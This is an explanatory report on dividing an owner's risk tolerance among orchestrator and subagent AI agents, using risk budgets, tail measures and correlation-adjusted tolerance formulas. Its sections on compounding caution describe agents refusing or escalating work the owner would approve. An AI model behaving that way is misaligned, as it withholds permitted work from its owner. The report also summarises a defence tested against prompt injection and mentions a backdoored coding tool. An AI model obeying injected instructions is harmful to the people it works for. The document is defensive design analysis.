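# Setting Consistent Risk Tolerances Across Orchestrator and Subagent AI Systems

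## What orchestrators, subagents and risk tolerance are

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language-model instances working on one job, each in a separate conversation, with program code to coordinate them. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* uses roughly this definition. In the orchestrator-subagent design, a lead model called the orchestrator splits the task, hands the parts to other models and combines what they return. A subagent is a model instance that works on one part of the task, usually with its own instructions, context and tools. The owner is the person or organisation that the system acts for and that bears its losses.

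These systems can be large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers, all without internet access, worked on a mathematical proof for 28.7 hours. Anthropic also studied daily office use among its own workforce. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their week. An AI laboratory is not a typical employer, but at that ratio people cannot check each action, so most of the limits on risk have to be built into the system.

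Each agent that can act has some chance of doing harm, and the owner bears the total risk. Setting consistent risk tolerances means choosing limits for the orchestrator and every subagent so that the total risk they allow matches what the owner accepts.

### How an orchestrator works

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) uses automated code review as an example. When a developer submits a change to a program, the orchestrator splits the review into four checks: security holes, test coverage, coding style, and fit with the program's architecture. It starts a subagent for each check and merges the four results into one review. Each subagent does only its own check and shuts down after returning the result.

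A subagent relies heavily on the instructions the orchestrator writes. According to Anthropic's account of its research system, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The list does not include a limit on risk. If the orchestrator doesn't set one, the subagent has only its training and any standing instructions to go by.

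Designs differ in how much the orchestrator does itself. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the main agent writes code and runs commands, and uses subagents when it needs to search a large codebase or look into a separate question. The orchestrator in *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) can only delegate a subtask or finish and give the final answer, so it cannot access files or run commands itself.

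Anthropic's guide to coordination describes four alternatives to the orchestrator-subagent pattern:

- Generator-verifier: one agent produces a draft and another accepts it or sends it back with comments, until the draft passes or the attempts run out.
- Agent teams: a coordinator hands out work, but the workers stay alive across many assignments and build up knowledge of their own area.
- Message bus: agents publish events and subscribe to the kinds they handle, and a router delivers them.
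- Shared state: agents read and write a common store, with no coordinator at all.

Production systems often mix these patterns. For most uses, Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents, because that pattern handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes the central orchestrator as a single point of control with broad oversight of the system's state. That makes it a natural place to keep a running total of risk. A shared store with no coordinator has no such place unless someone builds one. But the guide also points out that an orchestrator that splits tasks badly or picks the wrong specialist degrades the work of every agent below it.

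It is often best to use no subagents. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and every added agent was another possible point of failure. Anthropic found that multiple agents consistently did better than one in three situations: when irrelevant material would clutter one agent's context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, and when specialised tools or instructions help. Anthropic's later article *Building agents* (2026) discusses when to merge subagents back into the main agent. Owners worried about risk have an additional reason to consider this, because each subagent they remove is one fewer that needs a risk limit.

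### What a subagent sees

A subagent usually works with only a small part of the information about a job. In the system that Ruan and colleagues built, it receives only an instruction and selected context. It returns a short summary, any files it produced, and error messages if it failed.

The narrowness is deliberate. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history runs to more than 2,000 tokens, nearly all irrelevant to the fault, so a subagent reads it and returns the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. The arrangement also suits current models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived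 peers.

But the same narrowness divides the information needed to judge risk among the agents. Reid and colleagues note that subagents generally cannot see the full task. A subagent about to delete a database table cannot tell from its own context whether three others are about to do something equally dangerous. The orchestrator can know about the other three, but it has only a summary of why this table looked safe to delete. When one subagent's finding affects another's work, that information has to pass through the orchestrator, and Anthropic warns that critical details are often lost after several such handoffs.

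Some instructions reach every level. The developer suwa_nobu explains in *Claude Code のサブエージェントにも CLAUDE.md は全部渡る。外す設定ができた* that Claude Code's subagents receive a project's entire standing instruction file, and that a September 2026 update added a setting to leave it out. Unless that setting is used, a line about caution in the file reaches the main agent and its subagents in the same words, whatever their tasks.

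Subagents can also start agents of their own. Ruan and colleagues cite a system called THREAD, in which an agent that meets a hard subproblem starts another agent for it, and that agent can do the same. A delegation chain is the path of handoffs from the owner through the orchestrator to a subagent, and on to any agents it starts. In long chains, errors build up from one handoff to the next. Long chains also make agents harder to count, because an orchestrator that started 20 subagents may have no record of the agents those 20 started.

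### Handing over work and handing over authority

An orchestrator can delegate work, meaning a goal to reach, and separately delegate authority, meaning the ability to change something in the world while reaching that goal.

Suppose two subagents are both told to remove a database table that no program uses any more. The first can edit a copy of the code. It can write the deletion script, test it on dummy data and hand it back, so someone can still catch the mistake if it has picked the wrong table. The second also has a password for the live database, and if it makes the same mistake there, it destroys customer records.

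Ruan and colleagues define an agent by four parts: instruction, context, tools and model. The instruction and context give the agent its goal and the information it has to work with, and the tools determine which actions it can take. Because the goal is separate from the available actions, an orchestrator can give an agent an ambitious instruction but only a few tools.

AORCHESTRA's results show that an orchestrator limited to delegating can lead a strong system. Using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, AORCHESTRA solved an average of 72% of tasks at the first attempt across three benchmarks, against 49% for the best rival system tested on all three. The comparison does not isolate the effect of denying the orchestrator direct authority, because AORCHESTRA also chose each subagent's context and tools more carefully than its rivals did.

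Ordinary products let owners make the same distinction. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference* for Claude Code, permission rules, hooks (scripts that run at set moments, such as just before a command) and each subagent's tool list control which tools the model can use and when it must ask first. Authority therefore has at least three levels: the model may use a tool freely, only after asking, or not at all. In *Fences, not Sandboxes*, the programmer Steve Yegge (2026) describes setting similar limits himself. He runs 50 to 60 agents to build a video game, and allows only those on one model, Claude Fable, to contact people, such as his accountant, by email or chat.

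Withholding a tool from an agent limits it more strongly than an instruction does. The instruction "Do not delete anything" works only as long as the model follows it, while an agent with no means of deletion cannot delete anything, even if it badly misreads its task.

### Tolerance, threshold and budget

Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, which is a specific way a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes how likely the failure is and how severe its consequences are. Following ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, they divide risk assessment into identifying what could happen, analysing how likely and how bad it would be, and evaluating whether that is acceptable. Their guide covers only the first two steps because what is acceptable depends on the organisation and its appetite for risk, so someone still has to make that judgement before an agent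 can act on it.

This report's running example is a system that maintains a company's software. In each run, an orchestrator divides the maintenance among 20 subagents. Most of them read code, write fixes and run tests, all of which is reversible. About four ask to take an irreversible action, one whose harm nobody can fully undo later, such as deleting old backups or dropping a table from the live database. It is not clear at the start which four will ask. The owner accepts at most a 1% chance of a harmful outage per run.

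That 1% is the owner's risk tolerance, the chance and size of loss the owner accepts from the whole system over a stated period. It applies to the whole run rather than to any one agent. A risk threshold is the point at which an individual agent must ask or stop instead of acting. A risk budget is a fixed amount of permitted risk that agents use up as they act and cannot copy.

| Term | What it applies to | In the example | After an action with a 0.1% chance of an outage |
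|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The whole system, over one run | At most a 1% chance of a harmful outage | Still 1% |
| Risk threshold | One agent's next action | Ask before any action above 0.25% | Still 0.25% |
| Risk budget | All the agents that draw on it | 1% at the start of the run | 0.9% left |

The 0.25% is the owner's 1% divided equally among four expected actions. This keeps the total risk within 1% if the system takes no more than four actions. But any number of subagents can be given the same threshold, and if 20 of them each act once at the limit, the total permitted risk is close to 5%. A shared budget prevents this because whatever one agent uses is no longer available to the others.

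All of this assumes that someone can put a number on the risk of a single action. That is hard in practice, and an estimate from the model proposing the action is another possible source of error. Rough numbers are still better than labels like "low" or "high", because they can be added up.

### How "be careful" goes wrong

If the owner writes "be careful" in the standing instructions instead of giving numbers, the system can be too timid or too reckless. A timid system refuses work that its owner would approve, or escalates it, which means passing the decision up to the orchestrator, an automated checker or a person. A reckless system takes risks that its owner would refuse.

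A system becomes too timid when each level adds its own safety margin. Suppose each of the four irreversible actions carries a 0.1% chance of an outage. The total is 0.4%, well within the owner's 1% limit, so the owner would approve all four. The orchestrator starts with an equal share of that limit, 0.25% per action, but it has been instructed to be careful and halves the figure to 0.125%. Each subagent has the same instruction and halves it again, to 0.0625%. Each action's risk now exceeds its limit, so none goes ahead, though either margin alone would have allowed all four. A third level of delegation that halved the limit again would cut it to about 0.03%.

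Something like this happens with current models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section titled "Keep caution from piling up", for agents that request unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. The advice is for agents generally, but caution can build up at more points in a delegation chain. In the workforce study that Fortin reports, interactive Claude sessions already spent about 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person to answer. Needless escalations add to that wait, and a person who has to review many harmless requests has less attention for a dangerous one.

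The same two-word instruction can also lead to recklessness if nobody tracks the total risk. As Reid and colleagues write, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Suppose each subagent takes "careful" to mean no more than a 1% chance of an outage from its own action, because 1% is the owner's figure. If four subagents act at that limit and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, nearly four times what the owner accepts. In an unusual run where all 20 act, it reaches 18%. In both cases, every subagent could truthfully report that it had stayed within 1%.

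Making a per-action limit stricter does not account for the number of actions in a run. Under the 0.0625% limit, a run could include a hundred small deletions, each with a 0.05% chance of causing an outage. Every deletion would pass, but together they would carry a risk of nearly 5%. The same limit would block a single action with a 0.1% risk that the owner would have readily approved, so a system can be both too cautious and too reckless in the same run.

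## Stating how much risk the whole system may take

Before setting a numerical limit, an owner has to settle which harms count, over what period, for which agents, and who decides. The owner then has to choose a measure, because a limit can apply to the average loss, the chance of any harm, or the worst cases. Which system ranks best can depend on the measure chosen.

An owner operates with some risk tolerance whether or not they write it down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this point about an AI company that promised only to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level. The review calls for a stated maximum for each kind of risk, ideally given as a probability and a severity.

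### Harms, period, agents and decision-maker

The owner in the running example limits the chance of a "harmful outage", which here means any outage that customers notice. Outages are only one kind of harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) lists three for agents that automate work on code: production outages, data loss and security regressions (changes that weaken a program's defences). A subagent that deletes the only copy of some old records may cause no outage, so a limit on outages would not cover it.

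How much risk the number allows depends heavily on the period it covers. If the system runs once every working day, a 1% chance of a harmful outage per run becomes a 92% chance of at least one in a year of 250 runs. An owner who wants no more than a 10% chance per year needs a limit of about 0.04% per run. The same limit applied per action is looser still, unless something also limits the number of actions.

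The set of agents should include the orchestrator, the 20 subagents and any agents those subagents start. It may also need to cover more than one system. If a company has five such systems, each limited to a 1% daily chance of an outage, and their failures are independent, it accepts close to a 5% daily chance of at least one outage.

Engineers can estimate how likely an outage is, but the owner should decide how much risk to accept, because the owner bears the loss. If the owner doesn't decide, whoever sets the permissions will, or the model will. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* examines which attitudes to risk should guide an agent's choices, since a risk-averse agent turns down high-variance bets that a less cautious agent would take. An owner who has not stated a tolerance cannot tell whether the model's attitude matches it.

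### Three ways to state a limit

Expected loss is the probability of each possible harm times its damage, summed over all possible harms. A probability cap limits the chance of any harm above a stated size. A tail cap limits losses in the worst cases, and the two common versions use value-at-risk and expected shortfall. Value-at-risk at 1% is the minimum loss in the worst 1% of cases, and expected shortfall at 1% is the average loss in those cases (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001, *Expected Shortfall*).

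Suppose the owner is choosing between two versions of the maintenance system. System A installs fixes directly on live servers and sometimes causes a short outage. System B tests fixes on a copy first, but it also restructures the live database, which in rare cases takes the service down for a day.

| Outcome of a run | Loss | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outage | $0 | 96% | 99.5% |
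| Short outage | $5,000 | 4% | 0% |
| Day-long outage | $30,000 | 0% | 0.5% |

The measures give these results:

| Measure, per run | System A | System B | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $200 | $150 | B |
| Chance of any outage | 4% | 0.5% | B |
| Value-at-risk at 1% | $5,000 | $0 | B |
| Expected shortfall at 1% | $5,000 | $15,000 | A |

The tail measures use only the worst 1% of runs. In System A, all of these runs lose $5,000, so the minimum and average losses are both $5,000. In System B, half of them lose $30,000 and the other half lose nothing, so the minimum loss is $0 and the average is $15,000.

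Expected loss suits an owner who can absorb any single loss and cares about the total over many runs. It is a poor guide for a small company that would have to close after a $30,000 loss, because that company may not survive long enough for the average to matter. Of the four measures, only expected shortfall makes System B look worse.

Whether a system meets the probability cap depends heavily on how the owner defines harm. System A breaks the owner's 1% limit and System B meets it. If the owner had counted only outages that cost more than $10,000, System A's probability of harm would be zero and the ranking would reverse. A 1% cap on the chance of losing more than $10,000 is the same rule as a 1% value-at-risk of at most $10,000. Neither the probability of harm nor value-at-risk depends on how far a loss exceeds the threshold, so both would stay the same for System B even if an outage cost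 $30 million.

Both tail measures need a lot of data. In about 61% of 100-run tests, System B would cause no outage, and the tester would then estimate an expected shortfall of zero. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model agents in financial markets, notes that the measures also assume stable loss distributions and known correlations. A new model version or a new kind of attack can suddenly change the loss distribution.

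### Expected loss in the Delegation Risk framework

The Delegation Risk Framework is a website that applies expected loss to systems of AI agents. Ozzie Gooen wrote it in a few days with substantial help from Claude, and its *About This Site* page describes the formulas and numbers as illustrative, not validated. It is useful as a worked method but offers no evidence about how often agents fail.

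Its main example is a research assistant with a coordinator (an orchestrator, in this report's terms), a summariser and a component that deploys code.

| Component | What goes wrong | Probability | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Misrepresents a paper | 2% | $5,000 | $100 |
| Summariser | Leaks proprietary data | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 |
| Code deployer | Deploys buggy code | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
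| Code deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.01% | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Sends a task to the wrong place | 1% | $2,000 | $20 |
| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 |

The total is $1,770, against a budget of $2,000 a month. The coordinator deploys nothing itself, yet it accounts for 29% of the total, almost entirely because it can give permissions to other components. An owner who counted only the components that act directly would leave out the coordinator's share.

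The method is convenient because expected losses can be added this way whether or not the components fail together. But the total doesn't show how severe a rare loss could be. Malicious code adds only $100 to the total, a tenth as much as buggy code, yet a single deployment of it would cost as much as 500 months of the budget.

The example also doesn't state what period its probabilities cover, though its budget is monthly. If the 5% chance of buggy code applies to each deployment and the system deploys 20 times a month, that line alone comes to $20,000 a month.

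The framework then adds a verifier that catches 99% of malicious deployments and gives a new total of $671. The total should be $1,671. The verifier cuts the malicious-code line from $100 to $1, but it does not address buggy code, and the published figure leaves out that $1,000. With the correct total, the owner pays for a verifier and still has 94% of the original expected loss, although the verifier removes most of the million-dollar risk.

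The framework gives each link in a delegation chain a trust score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores. If an owner trusts a coordinator at 0.8 and the coordinator trusts an executor at 0.7, the owner's trust in the executor is 0.56. According to the *Risk Inheritance Calculator* page, this assumes that each score is a probability of correct behaviour and that failures are independent.

Unless we assume that the coordinator and the executor fail independently, their scores give only a range for how often both behave correctly. The coordinator fails on 20% of tasks and the executor on 30%. If they never fail on the same task, both behave correctly on 50% of tasks. If the executor also fails on every task where the coordinator fails, both behave correctly on 70%. The product of the scores, 0.56, lies between these figures. The *Risk Inheritance Algorithms* page recommends multiplying for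 safety-critical systems as the "most conservative" rule, but the worst case is lower than the product, and so is the 0.504 that the same page gets by adding a discount for each handoff. The range widens as the chain gets longer. For a chain with scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70, the product is 0.532 and the possible values run from 0.45 to 0.70.

Multiplying the scores also assumes that no later agent catches an earlier mistake. The result is a probability, so it can't measure the size of a loss. In the research-assistant example, the scores multiply to about 0.81. Under the framework, this means that about 19% of the code deployer's potential damage passes back to the human. But the 19% is at most the chance that something in the chain goes wrong. If the deployer takes the service down, the owner bears the whole $20,000.

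### Why value-at-risk can penalise pooling

An owner who limits each subagent separately wants the whole system to stay within the sum of those limits, but value-at-risk does not guarantee this. Suppose two subagents each have a 0.6% chance of causing a $30,000 outage. Each subagent's value-at-risk at 1% is $0 because its chance of causing any loss is below 1%. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one causes an outage is about 1.2%, so the pair's value-at-risk is $30,000, even though the individual values sum to $0.

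Expected shortfall works better here. It is $18,000 for each subagent, or $36,000 added together, and about $30,100 for the pair if they fail independently. If the subagents always failed together, the pair would have a 0.6% chance of losing $60,000. Its expected shortfall would rise to exactly $36,000, but its value-at-risk would fall back to $0, making the pair look safer than one whose subagents fail independently.

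Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, give a similar example with two bonds. Each bond has a 3% chance of paying 70, a 2% chance of paying 90 and otherwise pays 100, and the two never default together. At the 5% level, each bond has a value-at-risk of 8.9, and the pair has 27.8. Splitting an investment evenly between the bonds gives a value-at-risk of 13.9, against 8.9 for putting it all in one, so an investor minimising value-at-risk would avoid diversifying. Expected shortfall is 13.9 for the even split and 20.9 for one bond, so an investor minimising expected shortfall would diversify.

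Value-at-risk lacks subadditivity, the property that the risk of a whole should never exceed the sum of the risks of its parts. Acerbi and Tasche prove that expected shortfall has it. The idea behind the proof is that a subagent's average loss in the whole system's worst 1% of runs cannot be higher than its average loss in its own worst 1%, because those are the runs where it loses most. This holds for every subagent, so the system's expected shortfall cannot exceed the sum of the subagents' expected shortfalls.

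Acerbi and Tasche explain the practical value with a bank that has several branches. If a regulator sets each branch's capital by that branch's own risk, it must know that the total is enough for the whole bank. An owner dividing a risk tolerance among subagents needs the same assurance. Expected shortfall provides it, even when the subagents fail together, as long as the estimate for each subagent is right.

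### Tail limits applied to agents

Value-at-risk can still work if each agent gets only part of the permitted probability. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) uses this approach to choose among teams of agents. It represents the possible ways of doing a job as a graph, where each connection is an agent and each route from start to finish is a team that could complete it. The algorithm looks for the route with the lowest value-at-risk.

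The algorithm splits the permitted probability, α, into small units and tries different ways of sharing them among the agents on a route. If the shares add up to α, the chance that at least one agent exceeds its own limit is at most α, however the failures are related. This follows from the union bound, which is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The algorithm builds routes one agent at a time, so it does not have to test every possible team.

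Shabadi and Alur tested the algorithm on simulated navigation, robot-arm and box-carrying tasks, using agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It found the same best route as an exhaustive search in every task, and its estimates were always within a couple of percentage points of the intended probability level. On a route of eight agents, the shares it chose ranged from 0% to 23% of the total, so an equal split would have been a poor fit.

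In an artificial test with correlated losses, the estimates stayed reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 and broke down at 1. At high correlation they overstate the risk, because the union bound still holds but counts one shared failure several times. An owner who relied on it would reject teams that were safe enough.

The method has two limitations for the maintenance system. First, it measures the largest loss that any one agent causes rather than the sum of losses, so four $5,000 outages count the same as one. This works better for safety violations, such as how close a drone came to a wall, than for financial losses. Second, it needs a loss score for every run, and the main comparison used 10,000 samples. Shabadi and Alur acknowledge that language-model agents may have no well-defined loss score, in which case the scores would have to come from costly and noisy judgements by people or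 other models.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, did test a tail limit on language models. Their system gives an agent's whole workflow one budget of 20 points. Before each step, it does the following:

1. It samples 200 possible outputs for the proposed action.
2. It scores the risk of each, using fixed rules (for example, whether the action sends data outside the company) and a second language model.
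3. It averages roughly the worst 5% of the scores, with slightly more weight on the highest.
4. It compares that average with the points left in the budget. If the action does not fit, the agent has to propose another, and after several failures the workflow ends with a safe default reply.

The main tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a user's request (direct) or in material the agent reads (indirect). Across four language models, the newest being GPT-5.2, direct attacks succeeded on average 77% of the time with no defence, 64% with the best rival defence and 45% with the tail budget. Indirect attacks succeeded 49%, 46% and 30% of the time, respectively. The agents completed about as many harmless tasks as before, but the method took 2.3 times as much computation.

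The most relevant result is that when an ordinary average replaced the tail average, direct attacks succeeded 79% of the time, no better than with no defence. An ordinary average is always lower than a tail average, so if the budget stayed at 20 points, the replacement also loosened the limit. But a looser limit should have let more harmless work through, and completed harmless tasks fell from 64% to 59%. This supports using the tail average, but the separate effect of each component is uncertain. Removing the extra weight on the highest scores raised direct attack success from 45% to 63%, which is more than such a small change should do, since those weights differ by only about 5%.

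Pan and colleagues measured a single agent under attack, whereas the maintenance system has many agents making ordinary mistakes. Their points are also not dollars or probabilities. Under the fixed rules, an irreversible action rated "high" adds 13.2 points before the second model adjusts the score. A budget of 20 would therefore allow one deletion, but about four subagents request one in each run. An owner would have to work out how the points correspond to real losses before using them to express a tolerance.

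### Harms with no common unit

Expected loss and expected shortfall both require damage to be measured on one scale, usually money. This lets an owner compare systems and add up different kinds of risk. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the conversion is not defensible for agents, because no exchange rate turns an exposed customer record into a dollar or a breach of the rules, and choosing a rate "hides a value judgement inside a constant".

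Suppose the owner prices an hour of outage at $5,000 and a leaked customer record at $10. A system that minimises expected loss will then leak up to 1,000 records to avoid a two-hour outage. The owner may never have intended that trade, and the customers did not agree to it. Whoever typed in the $10 made the decision, probably without asking anyone senior. Putting a price on a prohibited action also lets the system take that action whenever the benefit is large enough.

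Stating risk in money also makes every loss look recoverable. Banks hold capital to cover losses, but a reserve cannot restore a deleted archive or make leaked data private again. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection and recovery cannot keep irreversible harm within a tail limit at any budget, and they conclude that only prevention works against it. Their proof assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action. That is true of review after the action, but a person who must approve a deletion before it runs can stop it, so advance approval counts as prevention.

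Their alternative is to keep the harms separate and ask which combinations of safeguards make all of them acceptable. The maintenance system's owner could keep the 1% limit on outages and set a much lower one for permanent loss of customer records. If one version of the system causes fewer outages and another loses fewer records, the owner has to choose between them. Combining the harms into a single dollar total would have settled that choice without showing the tradeoff.

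For some harms, nobody can estimate a probability. *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot*, from the reinsurer Gen Re, discusses an attack that corrupts an AI coding tool so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. Insurers have no record of such an event to estimate from, but they can state the most they could lose. If the backdoor affected 4,000 policies with a limit of $2 million each, that ceiling would be $8 billion. An owner can set this kind of ceiling by withholding access, for example to payment records.

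## How risk tolerance should differ between orchestrator and subagent

Once an owner has stated a tolerance for the whole system, each agent needs a rule for its own actions. The owner could give every subagent the full tolerance or divide it equally among them. The right choice depends on how often the subagents' actions go wrong together, and on whether the limit applies to money gained and lost or to the chance of any harm.

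### The managers' gamble

Companies faced this problem long before AI. In *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly*, a 2017 interview with Outlook Business, the behavioural economist Richard Thaler describes a question he put to 22 executives at a publishing company, each of whom ran a magazine or newspaper. He asked whether they would make an investment with a 50% chance of returning $2 million and a 50% chance of losing $1 million. Only three said they would, but their chief executive wanted all of them to. One manager explained that success might earn him a pat on the back and a small bonus, while failure could get him fired.

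Thaler's book *Misbehaving* has slightly different numbers. According to Enterprise Garage's summary of it, *The “narrow framing” and “dumb principal” problem in corporate innovation*, three of 23 executives accepted their projects, and Thaler told the chief executive that the projects were independent. With all 23 projects, the company has an expected profit of $11.5 million and a 4.7% chance of losing money overall. With only the three accepted projects, it has an expected profit of $1.5 million and a 12.5% chance of an overall loss. The executives' caution therefore lowers expected profit and makes an overall loss more likely.

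Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attribute this kind of caution to a strong tendency to treat each decision as unique, which economists call narrow framing. People consider each choice apart from the others they will face, so they overlook how much good and bad results offset each other. Thaler puts more of the blame on the chief executive, whose reward system made it sensible for each manager to refuse.

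A subagent has no job to lose, but it frames decisions even more narrowly than a manager does, because it usually cannot see any of the other subagents' actions. An owner can also accidentally recreate the managers' incentives by writing an instruction that lists failures to avoid but mentions no benefits, which encourages the subagent to refuse.

### Whether there is safety in numbers

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson argued that an unacceptable gamble does not become acceptable just because it is repeated many times. He had offered a colleague a coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such tosses.

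Samuelson proved that this pair of answers is inconsistent for anyone who maximises expected utility (the average value they place on the possible outcomes) and would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth the sequence could lead to. After 99 tosses, such a person would refuse the last one. That makes the 99th toss the last, so they would refuse it too, and so on back to the first. A long sequence makes a loss less likely but raises the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. Similarly, an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers doubles its possible losses. Dividing the same ships among more owners of the insurer reduces the risk to each owner.

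The colleague could have made his answers consistent by refusing the sequence or by accepting the single toss. In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, Rabin and Bazerman (2019) recommend accepting. The toss is one of thousands of modest risks in a lifetime, and the chance of losing money over 100 such tosses is only about 1 in 2,300 (not 1 in 700, as they state). They want managers to ignore risk and maximise expected value in nearly all decisions, except when losses threaten the firm's survival or risks are highly correlated.

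They also show that inconsistency is harmful in itself. Suppose a manager approves a coin flip that gains $8 million or loses $6 million, then refuses one that gains $10 million or loses $6 million. Swapping the two decisions would leave the possible loss unchanged and add $2 million to the possible gain. The same thing happens when two subagents apply different tolerances, and neither can notice it.

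A system of agents may be justified in making bolder choices when its owner's risk tolerance is large compared with the stakes of any one action, but not simply because it has many subagents.

### The tolerance each subagent should apply

An owner's tolerance for financial risk can be stated as a single dollar figure, T. A common approach assumes an exponential utility function, u(x) = −e^(−x/T), in which a larger T means less aversion to risk. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) gives the rule of thumb that T is roughly the amount r at which someone is indifferent between doing nothing and a coin flip that wins r or loses half of r. Thaler's gamble has this form, so the managers who refused it were acting as if their T was below about $2 million.

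The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that its owner values as much as the gamble. For a normally distributed gamble with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is μ − σ²/(2T). The term σ²/(2T) is the penalty for risk.

Now suppose that n subagents each propose an action with the same μ and σ, and that the results of any two have correlation ρ, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). If the results are jointly normal, the tolerance that each subagent should use follows in four steps:

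1. The expected total is nμ.
2. The variance of the total is nσ² from the actions themselves, plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. This comes to nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ).
3. The owner's certainty equivalent for all n actions, divided by n, is μ − σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/(2T).
4. A subagent that sees only its own action and uses tolerance t calculates μ − σ²/(2t). This equals the owner's figure when t = T/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

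If the actions are independent, each subagent should use the owner's full T, however many subagents there are. This agrees with Samuelson's theorem that an owner who would refuse one such action should refuse 20. It also makes narrow framing harmless, as long as the subagent has the right T. If the actions always succeed or fail together, each subagent should use T/n. Between these two cases, the right tolerance falls quickly as ρ rises, and faster when there are more subagents.

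### Why dividing the tolerance is tempting

Tolerances do add up when people share losses. Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, studied groups whose members share risk by contract. Smith shows that in an efficient split of a small gamble, each member's share is proportional to their own tolerance, and the group's tolerance is the sum of its members'. With exponential utilities, this holds for gambles of any size. In his example, three shareholders with tolerances of $2 million, $3.33 million and $3 million hold 24%, 40% and 36% of the gamble, and their combined tolerance is $8.33 million.

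Twenty people with a tolerance of $2,000 each could therefore form a group with a tolerance of $40,000, in which each member bears only a twentieth of every loss. If an owner gives each of 20 subagents a tolerance of $2,000 and has each one judge the full stakes of its own action, the owner is comparing one member's tolerance with the whole group's loss. The publishing managers made a similar comparison when they weighed the company's $1 million loss against their own careers.

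Wilson's theory also covers members who disagree about the probabilities. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrects his main result for that case, showing that linear contracts (a fixed sum plus a fixed fraction of the result) are sufficient for a syndicate but not necessary. None of this theory gives a reason to divide T among subagents, because the owner bears all the losses.

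### Twenty optional changes

Suppose each of the 20 subagents in the maintenance system proposes one optional, reversible change, such as moving a job to a cheaper server. Each change saves $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $4,000, because some changes slow the service and cost more than they save. The owner's T is $40,000.

If the results are independent, the risk penalty is $200 per change, so each change is worth $800 to the owner and all 20 should go ahead. A subagent given T/20, or $2,000, calculates a penalty of $4,000, values its change at −$3,000, and rejects it. All 20 subagents do the same, and the owner loses changes worth $16,000 in total.

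Correlation lowers the combined value of all 20 changes, which falls to zero at ρ of about 0.21 and to −$6,800 at ρ = 0.3. Making fewer changes is still worthwhile in that last case, so the owner shouldn't refuse them all. The table compares the best number of changes with what happens if every subagent uses the tolerance from step 4.

| ρ | Tolerance per subagent | Subagents that act | Value to owner | Best number to act | Value to owner |
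|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | 20 | $16,000 | 20 | $16,000 |
| 0.1 | $13,800 | 20 | $8,400 | 20 | $8,400 |
| 0.15 | $10,400 | 20 | $4,600 | 14 | $5,740 |
| 0.3 | $6,000 | 0 | $0 | 7 | $3,080 |
| 1 | $2,000 | 0 | $0 | 2 or 3 | $1,200 |

Up to a correlation of about 0.1, the formula gives the best result. Above that, it still correctly shows whether making all 20 changes is better than making none, but making only some of them would be better than either. No other tolerance would fix this, because identical subagents that apply the same rule to identical changes will either all act or all not act.

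At ρ = 0.3, the best number of changes to make is seven. A subagent cannot work that out alone because it doesn't know how many others are proposing changes or how closely their results are linked. If each subagent acted at random with a probability of 35%, seven would act on average. This would be worth about $2,800 to the owner, nearly as much as the best result. But someone who knows n and ρ would still have to choose the 35%, and if some changes are better than others, random choice will often pick the wrong ones.

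The size of T matters as much as the correlation. Smith cites a rule of thumb that sets a company's T at about 20% of its market value, or $2 million for a company worth $10 million. He argues that even this is too low if the shareholders are reasonably diversified, and that T should then be at least the value of the company. With T at $2 million, the risk penalty in the example is $4 per change if the results are independent and $80 per change if they are perfectly correlated, so all 20 should go ahead in both cases. An owner of that size needs to worry about correlation only when the possible losses are much larger, but 20 modest changes can be a serious risk for a small firm or a project with its own limited funds.

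### Why a cap on harm works differently

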